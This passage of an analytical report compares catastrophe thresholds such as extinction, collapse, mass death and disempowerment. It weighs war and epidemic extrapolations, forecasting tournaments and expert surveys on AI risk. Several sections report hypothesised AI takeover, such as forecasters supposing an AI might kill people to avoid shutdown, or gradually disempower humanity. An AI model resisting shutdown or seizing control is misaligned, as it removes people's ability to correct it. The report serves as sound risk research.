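3. In the version that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted, each war has a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people.
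4. Over 39 wars, the chances come to about 18 percent and 1.2 percent.

Published exponents for war deaths average 1.6, against 2 for Steinhardt's rule on the same scale, so the tail for wars is even longer. Doubling the number of deaths cuts the chance that a war reaches it by only about a third. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average, which is impossible because deaths can't exceed the world's population of eight billion, so the curve must eventually fall faster than the power law.

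Clare and Martin could not find where the curve stops applying. Only two of the studies they reviewed tested other curves, and both found alternatives that fitted the data about as well. A colleague objected that a war would hardly continue once 90 percent of people were dead. Other scholars have suggested that public pressure to make peace grows as more people are drawn in, and that enormous wars are too complicated to run. Clare and Martin found neither explanation fully convincing. They accept that 19th-century armies could not have killed everyone, even though a war in the 1860s may have killed more than half the people of Paraguay. They think nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons have removed that limit.

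Clare and Martin also report two forecasts about nuclear war that are hard to reconcile. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45 percent chance that at least 1,000 nuclear detonations would kill more than four billion people, and on a similar question a 2 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Clare and Martin consider the 45 percent too high. The 1/severity rule would make extinction half as likely as the death of half of humanity, so the gap also shows that forecasters expect the probability to fall much more steeply between those two outcomes than the rule implies.

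#### A disagreement by a factor of two billion

In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo reached a very different answer from similar data. He used annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end humanity if people kept having children. He fitted 111 kinds of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. The median estimate from the 100 that fitted best was 6.36 × 10^−14 extinctions a year, or about one in 16 trillion years.

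| Method | Yearly chance that war causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Clare's estimate, from Braumoeller's power law | 1 in 8,100 |
| Grilo's best-fitting power law | 1 in 8,200 |
| A tenth of the chance of a war with a billion battle deaths | 1 in 19,000 |
| Grilo's median of 100 curves | 1 in 16 trillion |

The first two figures are close, so the choice between deaths per year and deaths per war matters much less than the choice of curve. The third uses a result from Aaron Clauset, a specialist in the statistics of conflict, who calculated a 50 percent chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years. Grilo converts this to 0.05 percent a year and mentions a guess that one in ten such wars would lead to extinction, though he distrusts guesses of that kind.

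In a reply to him, Clare conceded that his own estimate was too high but thought this one overcorrected. He argued that the years of a single war are not independent, and that the Second World War was so much larger than earlier wars because globalization and new technologies such as machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible. He also found it hard to believe that the current world, with over 12,000 nuclear warheads and several wars involving nuclear powers or their allies, would lead to extinction only once in 15 trillion years.

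Grilo answered that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since 1962, and that conflict deaths as a share of humanity show no clear trend over 600 years. He meant the tiny figure only as a starting point before considering new weapons. He later repeated the exercise with conflicts from 1400 to 2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) and again concluded that past deaths give no reason to expect extinction.

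The data cannot settle this, because about 100 of his curves fit almost equally well and give yearly extinction risks from zero to 15.7 percent. Humanity's survival through the 199 years of data rules out the highest of these. But humanity would survive 199 years about 98 percent of the time at the power law's rate of 1 in 8,200, and practically always at 1 in 16 trillion, so its survival is very weak evidence for choosing between those two rates.

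His result depends on his choice to combine the disagreeing curves by taking their median. In an equally weighted mean of the 111 curves, the power law alone would contribute about 1 in 900,000 a year, 17 million times his median. He objects that one badly fitting model can dominate a mean. That is a fair reason to give such a model little weight, but the power law's weight would have to be less than one in a billion to bring the answer down to his figure. Such a low weight is hard to justify when he writes that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

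Clauset told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and advised against judging by eye where the tail of the distribution bends, because there are so few of the largest events. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a similar warning about human extinction in general, which would require events that were very improbable in the past or have never happened.

### Extrapolating from epidemics

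The same method produces a different result for epidemics. Grilo found that the distribution of yearly epidemic deaths, as a share of humanity, has a tail that falls off too slowly to make extinction practically impossible. Years in which epidemics killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity account for 94 percent of the expected harm.

Some of the worst years in Grilo's data are from the 1500s, when Old World diseases reached the Americas. A reader pointed out that no large population today is isolated from the rest of the world's diseases, so those years exaggerate the present risk from natural disease. Grilo agreed and guessed that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion.

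*Pandemic risk* cites a model made for the insurance industry that puts the yearly chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 percent, which implies a 39 to 63 percent chance of at least one in a century. Steinhardt's rule gives 0.9 percent a year for disasters of every kind that kill at least as large a share of humanity as he thinks the 1918 influenza did. The two rates agree only if influenza causes more than half of all such disasters, but it accounts for only one of the five events on his list at that level. Either the model's rate is too high, or medicine, travel and population density have made influenza a larger share of the danger than it was.

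Six other influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of humanity, equivalent to two to six million people in 2017, so none would reach ten million deaths today. All six came from naturally evolved viruses, so rates based on them leave out the risk from engineered pathogens.

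## The level of harm that AI warnings, surveys and forecasts name

The best-known warnings about AI concern human extinction, which no past technology has caused. Surveys and forecasts cover a wider range of harms, from 50 deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Some of the gravest claims are about a loss of control that could happen without killing anyone.

### Public warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed.

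The word "extinction" sets the threshold, but the sentence gives no probability or date. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who put it at one in two. The two kinds of disaster it uses for comparison have so far been much smaller than extinction. The signatories compared priorities, but the press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which readers could easily take as a comparison of likelihood or deaths.

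Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are much more specific in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at thinking) with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say this is not hyperbole. Their threshold is slightly higher than the one used here for extinction, which allows for a few survivors. Their claim is conditional, and they think governments can still prevent anyone from building such a system.

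People can agree with their policy without accepting their threshold. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who endorsed the book, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks their proposals deserve serious consideration.

The research group AI Impacts used a broader wording in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked how likely AI was to cause "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 percent. Someone who expects AI to take control and leave everyone alive could give the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone, so the 5 percent is not a forecast of extinction alone. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so answers to such questions are clearly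 rough.

In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk and AI safety answered a similar question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The respondents were self-selected and unusually concerned. Some noted that permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if human values survived it.

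### The tournament of 2022

Clancy's estimates of lasting disruption rested on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and published in 2023. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Forecasting ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the forecasts are a record of past opinion.

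The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, mostly from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
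|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Domain experts also gave higher forecasts for all causes combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecasts as 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction.

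#### From catastrophe to extinction

The last column is roughly the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would go on to kill almost everyone. This reading works because extinction by 2100 would have to include a catastrophe. For the population to fall from eight billion to 5,000 in 75 years, an average of about 60 percent of the people alive would have to die in each five-year period.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On these forecasts, which of the two a government would worry about more depends on whether it wants to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions of people or only extinction.

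Under Steinhardt's rule, frequency falls in proportion to severity, so the ratio would be 10 percent for every cause. The superforecasters' ratio for all causes combined is close to that, but only because it averages over causes with very different ratios. Their ratio is almost 20 percent for AI and about 2 percent for nuclear weapons.

The forecasters' arguments may explain this. They thought the main obstacle to extinction was that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Nuclear war has the same limit, since no army would keep fighting to reach the last people on remote islands. But some forecasters thought an AI might attack people to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to live. An AI with such goals could keep going after a tenth of humanity had died, whereas wars and epidemics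 tend to subside.

There are reasons not to lean heavily on the ratio:

- It divides one median by another, and the person with the median forecast for extinction may not be the person with the median forecast for catastrophe.
- It changes with the date. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio is 1 percent for 2030, 4 percent for 2050 and 18 percent for 2100. Their nuclear ratio also rises, from 0.2 to 2 percent, so growing AI capabilities can't be the whole explanation.
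- It is much lower among the forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts. In the top fifth by that measure, it was 5 percent for 16 superforecasters and 8 percent for five domain experts.

The institute used that measure to reward long-range forecasts because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. The measure's value as a guide to accuracy is uncertain. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

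Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the form of the question. In a separate survey of the public, extinction estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament less, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change an extinction forecast of 0.38 percent, and therefore the ratio, by more than any of the adjustments above.

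After the tournament, some participants answered a question closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. They estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, with cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely. The median was 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for domain experts. Superintelligence is a stronger condition than AGI, but the gap between these estimates and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is still very large, so most of the disagreement must be about what such a system would do rather than whether anyone will build it.

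### Newer surveys at three levels of harm

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, kept the tournament's threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, but asked about worlds with different rates of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

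| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the rapid-progress forecast for 2100 is below the 12 percent that domain experts gave in 2022. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure need not mean that anyone became less worried.

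In the rapid world, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent. The institute calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI, which is a better method than dividing medians. The median share was about two-thirds, compared with about 30 percent in the slow world. The institute published no extinction forecast with these results, so the ratio from 2022 has no newer equivalent. If that ratio of 25 percent still held, the experts' forecasts of 2 and 10 percent would imply a chance of extinction between 0.5 and 2.5 percent.

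The survey also asked about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The same experts gave a probability of 1 to 5 percent to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, either of which could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

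Between these two levels is a study by Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks by the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. The scale had five levels of harm. The University of Queensland (2026) describes the highest level, catastrophic, as any of the following:

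- more than one million deaths
- more than $100 billion in financial losses
- a global collapse of democracy and civil rights

The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10 percent likely to have a catastrophic outcome if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With practical measures in place, the number fell to five. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study and directs the research group MIT FutureTech, said the estimates were incredibly worrying.

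Eighteen separate risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. They probably aren't, because the same weak safeguards could lead to several catastrophes. The combined chance could be anything from a little over 10 percent upwards.

The three alternatives also differ greatly in size. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI failure as costly as Katrina would count as catastrophic. The table compares definitions that include both a death toll and a sum of money.

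| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković's example, 2008 | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Delphi study, 2026 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| State AI laws | 50 dead or badly injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The Delphi study and the forecasting panel set the same threshold for financial damage, but their thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of 20,000. A forecast using either definition might mostly reflect costly accidents, in which case a reader who remembers only the death threshold would misjudge what the experts expect.

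In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population and allows for eventual recovery. Their examples include mass unemployment and the 1918 influenza, which infected perhaps a third of humanity but killed far less than a tenth. This threshold is much lower than the tournament's, which uses the same percentage but counts deaths.

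### Disempowerment

The tournament's questions were about how many people die, which leaves out the outcome that the AI Impacts survey put beside extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints:

1. No living humans remain.
2. Humanity permanently loses the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization.
3. Humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and every realistic way of regaining it.

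The endpoints can overlap, and the third can happen in a rich and healthy world. For example, it could begin with reasonable decisions. A company lets an AI system set prices, a ministry lets one allocate budgets and an army lets one plan supplies, because the systems do these jobs better than people. Over time, the officials who could have overruled the systems lose the skill or authority to do so, and the institutions that might have reversed the arrangement stop working. People may still have the formal power to decide but no practical way to use it.

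Disempowerment depends on whether people can still change the objectives and take back authority. Delegation alone does not qualify, since people already leave many decisions to machines and specialists they do not understand. A temporary loss of control does not qualify either.

The total probability of an existential catastrophe then has two parts:

P(existential) = p × (1 − Q) + g

Here p is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints, and g is the chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe, which includes gradual disempowerment. The paper gives no values, but invented ones show how the formula works. If p is 10 percent and Q is 80 percent, the first part is 2 percent. If g is 3 percent, the total is 5 percent, so most of the danger comes from a process that never kills large numbers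 of people.

The tournament's ratio of extinction to catastrophe estimates only part of 1 − Q, because it covers the first endpoint but not the other two, and it leaves out g. This may explain some of the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and those of the philosopher Toby Ord, which Hadshar compares. Ord estimates the chance that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed by 2120, which includes disempowerment. His 0.1 percent for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 percent for extinction, but his 10 percent for AI is 26 times their 0.38 percent. The broader definition adds little for nuclear war, which is unlikely to take control from people without killing many of them, but it could add a lot for AI. Ord may also be more worried about AI, and these numbers are not enough to separate the two explanations.

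#### An attempt to measure it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

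The organisers first wanted a definition close to Ord's, but could not find a satisfying way to decide whether a permanent dystopia had happened. They settled on extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Unrecoverable collapse meant the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

One AI safety researcher objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. He thought an AI takeover would probably produce a booming economy in which whoever held power kept some people alive. That scenario would meet neither condition, even if people had little say in running the world. The worried participants seem to have had deadlier events in mind, since their median estimate of the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within five years was 32 percent, compared with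 1 percent for the sceptics.

The two groups' estimates were much closer on a question that covered the next thousand years and counted major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The median was 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The worried group's estimate was a third higher, whereas on the original question it had been about 170 times the sceptics'. The new question changed both the harm and the time window, so it is not clear which change mattered more. But the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, which suggests that much of the original disagreement was about timing.

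The groups also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. This displacement would count as disempowerment in the sense used here only if people could not take control back, which the question did not specify.

Political measures are easier to forecast. Experts in the 2026 panel gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the ten largest economies besides China and Russia will be authoritarian by 2040. Many countries have reversed such changes. Authoritarian rule also leaves some people in control, so it is at most a warning sign that humanity as a whole is losing control.

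The closest historical cases to human disempowerment are conquests, such as those in the Americas after 1492, but in those cases other people took power. None of the 24 technologies has taken control from humanity as a whole, and none before the computer could have acted on its own decisions. A count of zero is therefore even less informative about disempowerment than about extinction.

### Harm that builds up

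Disempowerment is easily confused with another kind of slow danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a very powerful system causes an abrupt event on a huge scale, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In the accumulative kind, the damage builds up through smaller harms:

1. AI causes local harms that people usually class as social or ethical problems, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs.
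2. These harms weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust, and each weakness makes the others worse.
3. A modest shock, which a healthier society would have absorbed, sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.
4. Civilization collapses and does not recover.

This argument affects how to count disasters. If the final shock were a drought or a bank failure unrelated to AI, AI could count as a contributing cause but not as a direct one. The collapse in the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC is a possible precedent, with dependence on traded bronze as the earlier weakness.

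Kasirzadeh's account also gives a reason not to treat extinction and everyday harm as separate subjects. Hinton, for example, has said that his concerns differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he does not consider existentially serious. If everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe, the two subjects are less separate than he suggests.

The third step is the weak point. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage is critical, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Societies also adapt to repeated harms, as they did to spam and computer viruses, and a stream of small failures might make institutions stronger. The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers could measure whether regions with more AI-related disruption recover more slowly from ordinary shocks such as bank failures and power cuts.

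An accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, so it would meet the threshold for global collapse if the time window were long enough or the final stage were quick. Gradual disempowerment might never include a collapse, so it might not meet that threshold either.

### The claims matched to the thresholds

The table matches each claim to the nearest threshold in this report and gives the number of the 24 technologies that met it. Only a few matches are exact. The Delphi study's one million deaths is a tenth of the nearest threshold, so the counts at one million deaths would be the same or higher. The forecasting panel's small event has almost the same death toll as the state laws, but its alternative monetary threshold is much higher.

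| Claim | Nearest threshold | Direct count | Contributing count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Human extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Human extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament of 2022, extinction | Human extinction | 0 | 0 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Human extinction for one half of the question, none for disempowerment | 0 for extinction | 0 for extinction |
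| Study of worried and sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Global collapse | 0 | 0 |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe | Global collapse | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament of 2022 and panel of 2026, catastrophe | A tenth of humanity within 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Delphi study, 2026 | Ten million deaths in one event | 0 | 5 |
| Panel of 2026, small event | More than 50 dead or badly injured | 15–20 | 23 |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment | None based on deaths | No count | No count |

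## When a count at one threshold answers a claim at another

An argument about AI can have its facts right and still fail when its evidence and its conclusion use different catastrophe thresholds. A count of disasters at a low threshold can limit claims about a higher one, because it includes every disaster that passes the higher threshold. A count at a high threshold leaves out smaller disasters, so it is almost no use against claims about a lower threshold. Thresholds based on deaths also can't be compared directly with collapse or disempowerment, which aren't measured in deaths.

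### Which thresholds contain others

An event that killed everyone would also kill a tenth of humanity, ten million people and more than 50 people. For any one cause, such as AI, and any one period, the probabilities must therefore run in this order:

P(extinction) ≤ P(a tenth of humanity) ≤ P(ten million deaths) ≤ P(more than 50 deaths)

The probability that a technology kills at least a given number of people is an upper limit on the probability that it kills more. Someone who gives AI a 3 percent chance of killing at least ten million people this century cannot consistently give it a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in that time.

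The order holds only if the world has more than 100 million people, since otherwise a tenth of humanity is fewer than ten million. The extinction must also be fairly quick. If people had too few children for several centuries, humanity could die out without any disaster killing a tenth of it within ten years. Most warnings about AI concern faster events.

The ceiling also applies to only one cause at a time. The rate at which plagues have killed a tenth of humanity limits the rate at which plagues could cause extinction, but it can't be used to limit the rate for AI without first showing that AI belongs in the same reference class as plague.

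A count of zero at a high threshold, such as extinction, is weak evidence about the count at lower ones. Suppose that each of the 24 technologies had caused a disaster that killed ten million people, and that each such disaster had a one in 100 chance of going on to kill everyone. Humanity would still have had a 79 percent chance of surviving all 24, so the absence of extinctions doesn't rule out such a history.

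Collapse and death toll are separate measures of a disaster. The collapse around 1200 BC destroyed the palace states of Greece but almost certainly killed far fewer than ten million people. The Black Death killed perhaps half of all Europeans, but most of their kingdoms survived.

| An event that meets this threshold | must also meet | but need not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A tenth of humanity, ten million deaths, 50 deaths, disempowerment | Global collapse, which requires survivors |
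| A tenth of humanity | Ten million deaths, 50 deaths | Extinction, global collapse, disempowerment |
| Ten million deaths | 50 deaths | Any of the others |
| Global collapse | None by definition | Any death toll, disempowerment |
| Disempowerment | None by definition | Any death toll, global collapse |

Extinction counts as disempowerment because no one would be left to control anything. In practice a global collapse would kill a great many people, but the definition doesn't include a minimum death toll.

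### Surviving fire

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI with fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. He argued that nobody foresaw what those would do, and that it was still good on balance that people went ahead with fire. He imagined an early worrier protesting that fire could kill people, "All of them!" He considered extinction from AI one distant possibility among many, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

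If AI resembles fire, the fact that humanity survived fire is some evidence against the claim that AI will kill everyone. But anyone who advises going ahead with AI as a whole also has to answer people who expect it to contribute to ten million deaths, or to the death of a tenth of humanity. The survival of the species doesn't address their concern.

Cowen's standard of net benefit doesn't help with this, because a technology can be well worth having and still contribute to a catastrophe. Railways and steam engines probably helped push the First World War's death toll past ten million, and few people would choose to have done without them. Someone could agree with Cowen about all his examples and still want precautions against a disaster of that size.

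Another argument in his article does apply at every threshold. He says destruction is easier to describe than slow adjustment, so people who speculate for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. This plausibly explains how a bias might arise, but not how large it is. An optimist who wants to use history against a warning of ten million deaths needs the count at that threshold. It is zero of 24 under direct attribution and five of 24 under contributing attribution, so it helps only an optimist who can defend using direct attribution.

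### COVID-19 as an argument about extinction

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to surpass people within years, uses a real disaster for the opposite purpose. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites the early weeks of COVID-19 to defend preparing for an AI catastrophe that critics call speculative. In March 2020 Cowen had contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic, with "base-raters", who trusted that the world rarely changes quickly. He leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right.

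As evidence of how large a disaster can be, COVID-19 supports a warning at the threshold of ten million deaths but not at any higher threshold. WHO estimates that it killed at most about 22 million people, and extinction would take about 360 times as many deaths. The AI Futures Project doesn't claim otherwise. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety, which is sound at any threshold.

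The growthers, though, had a curve of cases to extrapolate, and influenza had already spread worldwide in 1889 and 1918. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction. The base-raters arguably chose the wrong base rate. The AI Futures Project replies that people at the time did not treat earlier pandemics as settling the matter. That is true, but it concerns how badly people reasoned, not how much evidence they had. The AI Futures Project also asks whether it is unfair to pick COVID-19 over scares that came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and answers that it wants only ordinary judgement under uncertainty. A fair test of alarmed forecasters would still need to include those scares.

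Small disasters can sometimes support an estimate for much larger ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The estimate has two parts:

1. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as the energy of an impact rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts too large for anyone to have seen.
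2. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, indicate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Wars and epidemics have no equally reliable relationship between size and frequency, which is why two analyses of similar war data could produce extinction estimates that differ by a factor of two billion. AI has neither a long record of small disasters nor a physical model relating their size to their frequency.

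### Deaths as evidence about control

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, and in separating the two they avoid the mistake of using one as evidence against the other. They argue as follows:

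1. Species cause extinctions by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment.
2. AI now does none of these, and depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs.
3. A superintelligent AI would know this and would want to keep people alive.
4. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories were fully automated. Each step towards that is a checkpoint where people can intervene.

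If these steps hold, they are good reasons to doubt extinction in the near future, but they don't rebut a claim about disempowerment. Richards and colleagues describe people as "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours", but people preserve plants without giving them any say in the matter. The checkpoints also protect humanity only if people can still halt the process when they reach one, and disempowerment removes that ability.

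Domesticated animals show how badly a death count can mislead here. More than a billion cattle are alive today, many times more than there ever were of their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in 1627. Domestication has been a success for cattle in numbers, but people decide where they live, when they breed and when they die.

Writers who worry about AI can make the same mistake when they cite extinct species. Neanderthals and mammoths are evidence about extinction. Someone who fears that AI will take control but leave people alive would learn more from cattle, which survive under human control and so would not appear on a list of species that people wiped out.

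One person's estimates of the two outcomes can differ widely. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated how likely AGI was to cause human extinction by 2070 and how likely it was to control the resources that people now control. The means ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent for extinction and from about 16 to 26 percent for control. The lowest mean for control is about four times the highest for extinction, so citing his extinction estimates would be a poor answer to someone worried about control.

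In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suggest that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used it to accumulate wealth and power. They ask why anyone would single out extinction when governments and companies could use AI to undermine freedom much sooner.

This record is more relevant to disempowerment than a list of death tolls, and it can help estimate how likely a small group is to use AI to dominate everyone else. But like the record of conquests, it only covers cases of some people losing power to others.

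### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by counting past cases at any threshold. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability, and that all three fail in this case.

They argue that extinction from AI is too unlike any past event to have a useful reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. But they think AI extinction is far more unusual than such cases. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, because none helps to estimate whether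 anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

**A model of the process.** Asteroids have one, and AI does not.

A good record of forecasting elections and similar events is little evidence of accuracy on very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore be excellent on ordinary questions and put the risk of extinction thousands of times too high without anyone noticing.

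They aim this argument at people who want to restrict AI because of high estimates, but it applies equally to optimists. If the industrial revolution is not a suitable reference class, then neither is a list of 24 technologies made up largely of its products. In that case, neither the 2 percent that the Jeffreys formula gives for extinction nor the raw rate of zero has a basis.

One reader commented on the post that the danger from asteroids can be estimated without considering anything people might do about them, but the danger from AI cannot, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The same is true of past technologies, since engineers added safety valves to boilers and governments regulated aircraft. The count of 24 therefore reflects both the technologies and the precautions people took, and it gives optimists no reason to expect the same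 record from a technology without precautions.

Forecasters might underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it, but Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justifying the numbers on those who want restrictions, because governments would be using the high estimates to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a democratic government, but it concerns who must prove what before the state acts. Accepting it gives no one more reason to think the risk is low.

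They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether the same uncertainty applies to this claim. If no one can say how large the risk is, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it. Their more modest recommendation, that governments choose policies that would help whether the risk turns out to be negligible or serious, is less vulnerable to this objection.

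### The replies

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus answered within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities help people say more precisely what they expect and reason about events that have no clear reference class. Stating a number makes a disagreement visible, though the number is not evidence. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean one chance in three or one in a million, so nobody can tell whether they disagree with him until he gives a number.

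In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which places AI alongside electricity and the internet. This doesn't contradict their earlier post, because the two deal with different outcomes. The essay uses past technologies mainly to predict how fast AI will spread, and it can draw on several cases, such as factories, which took nearly forty years to gain much from electric motors. The earlier post is about extinction, for which there are no past cases.

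The essay describes the outcome its writers consider the median and gives no probabilities. A reader could accept it completely and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, because a median doesn't show how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be.

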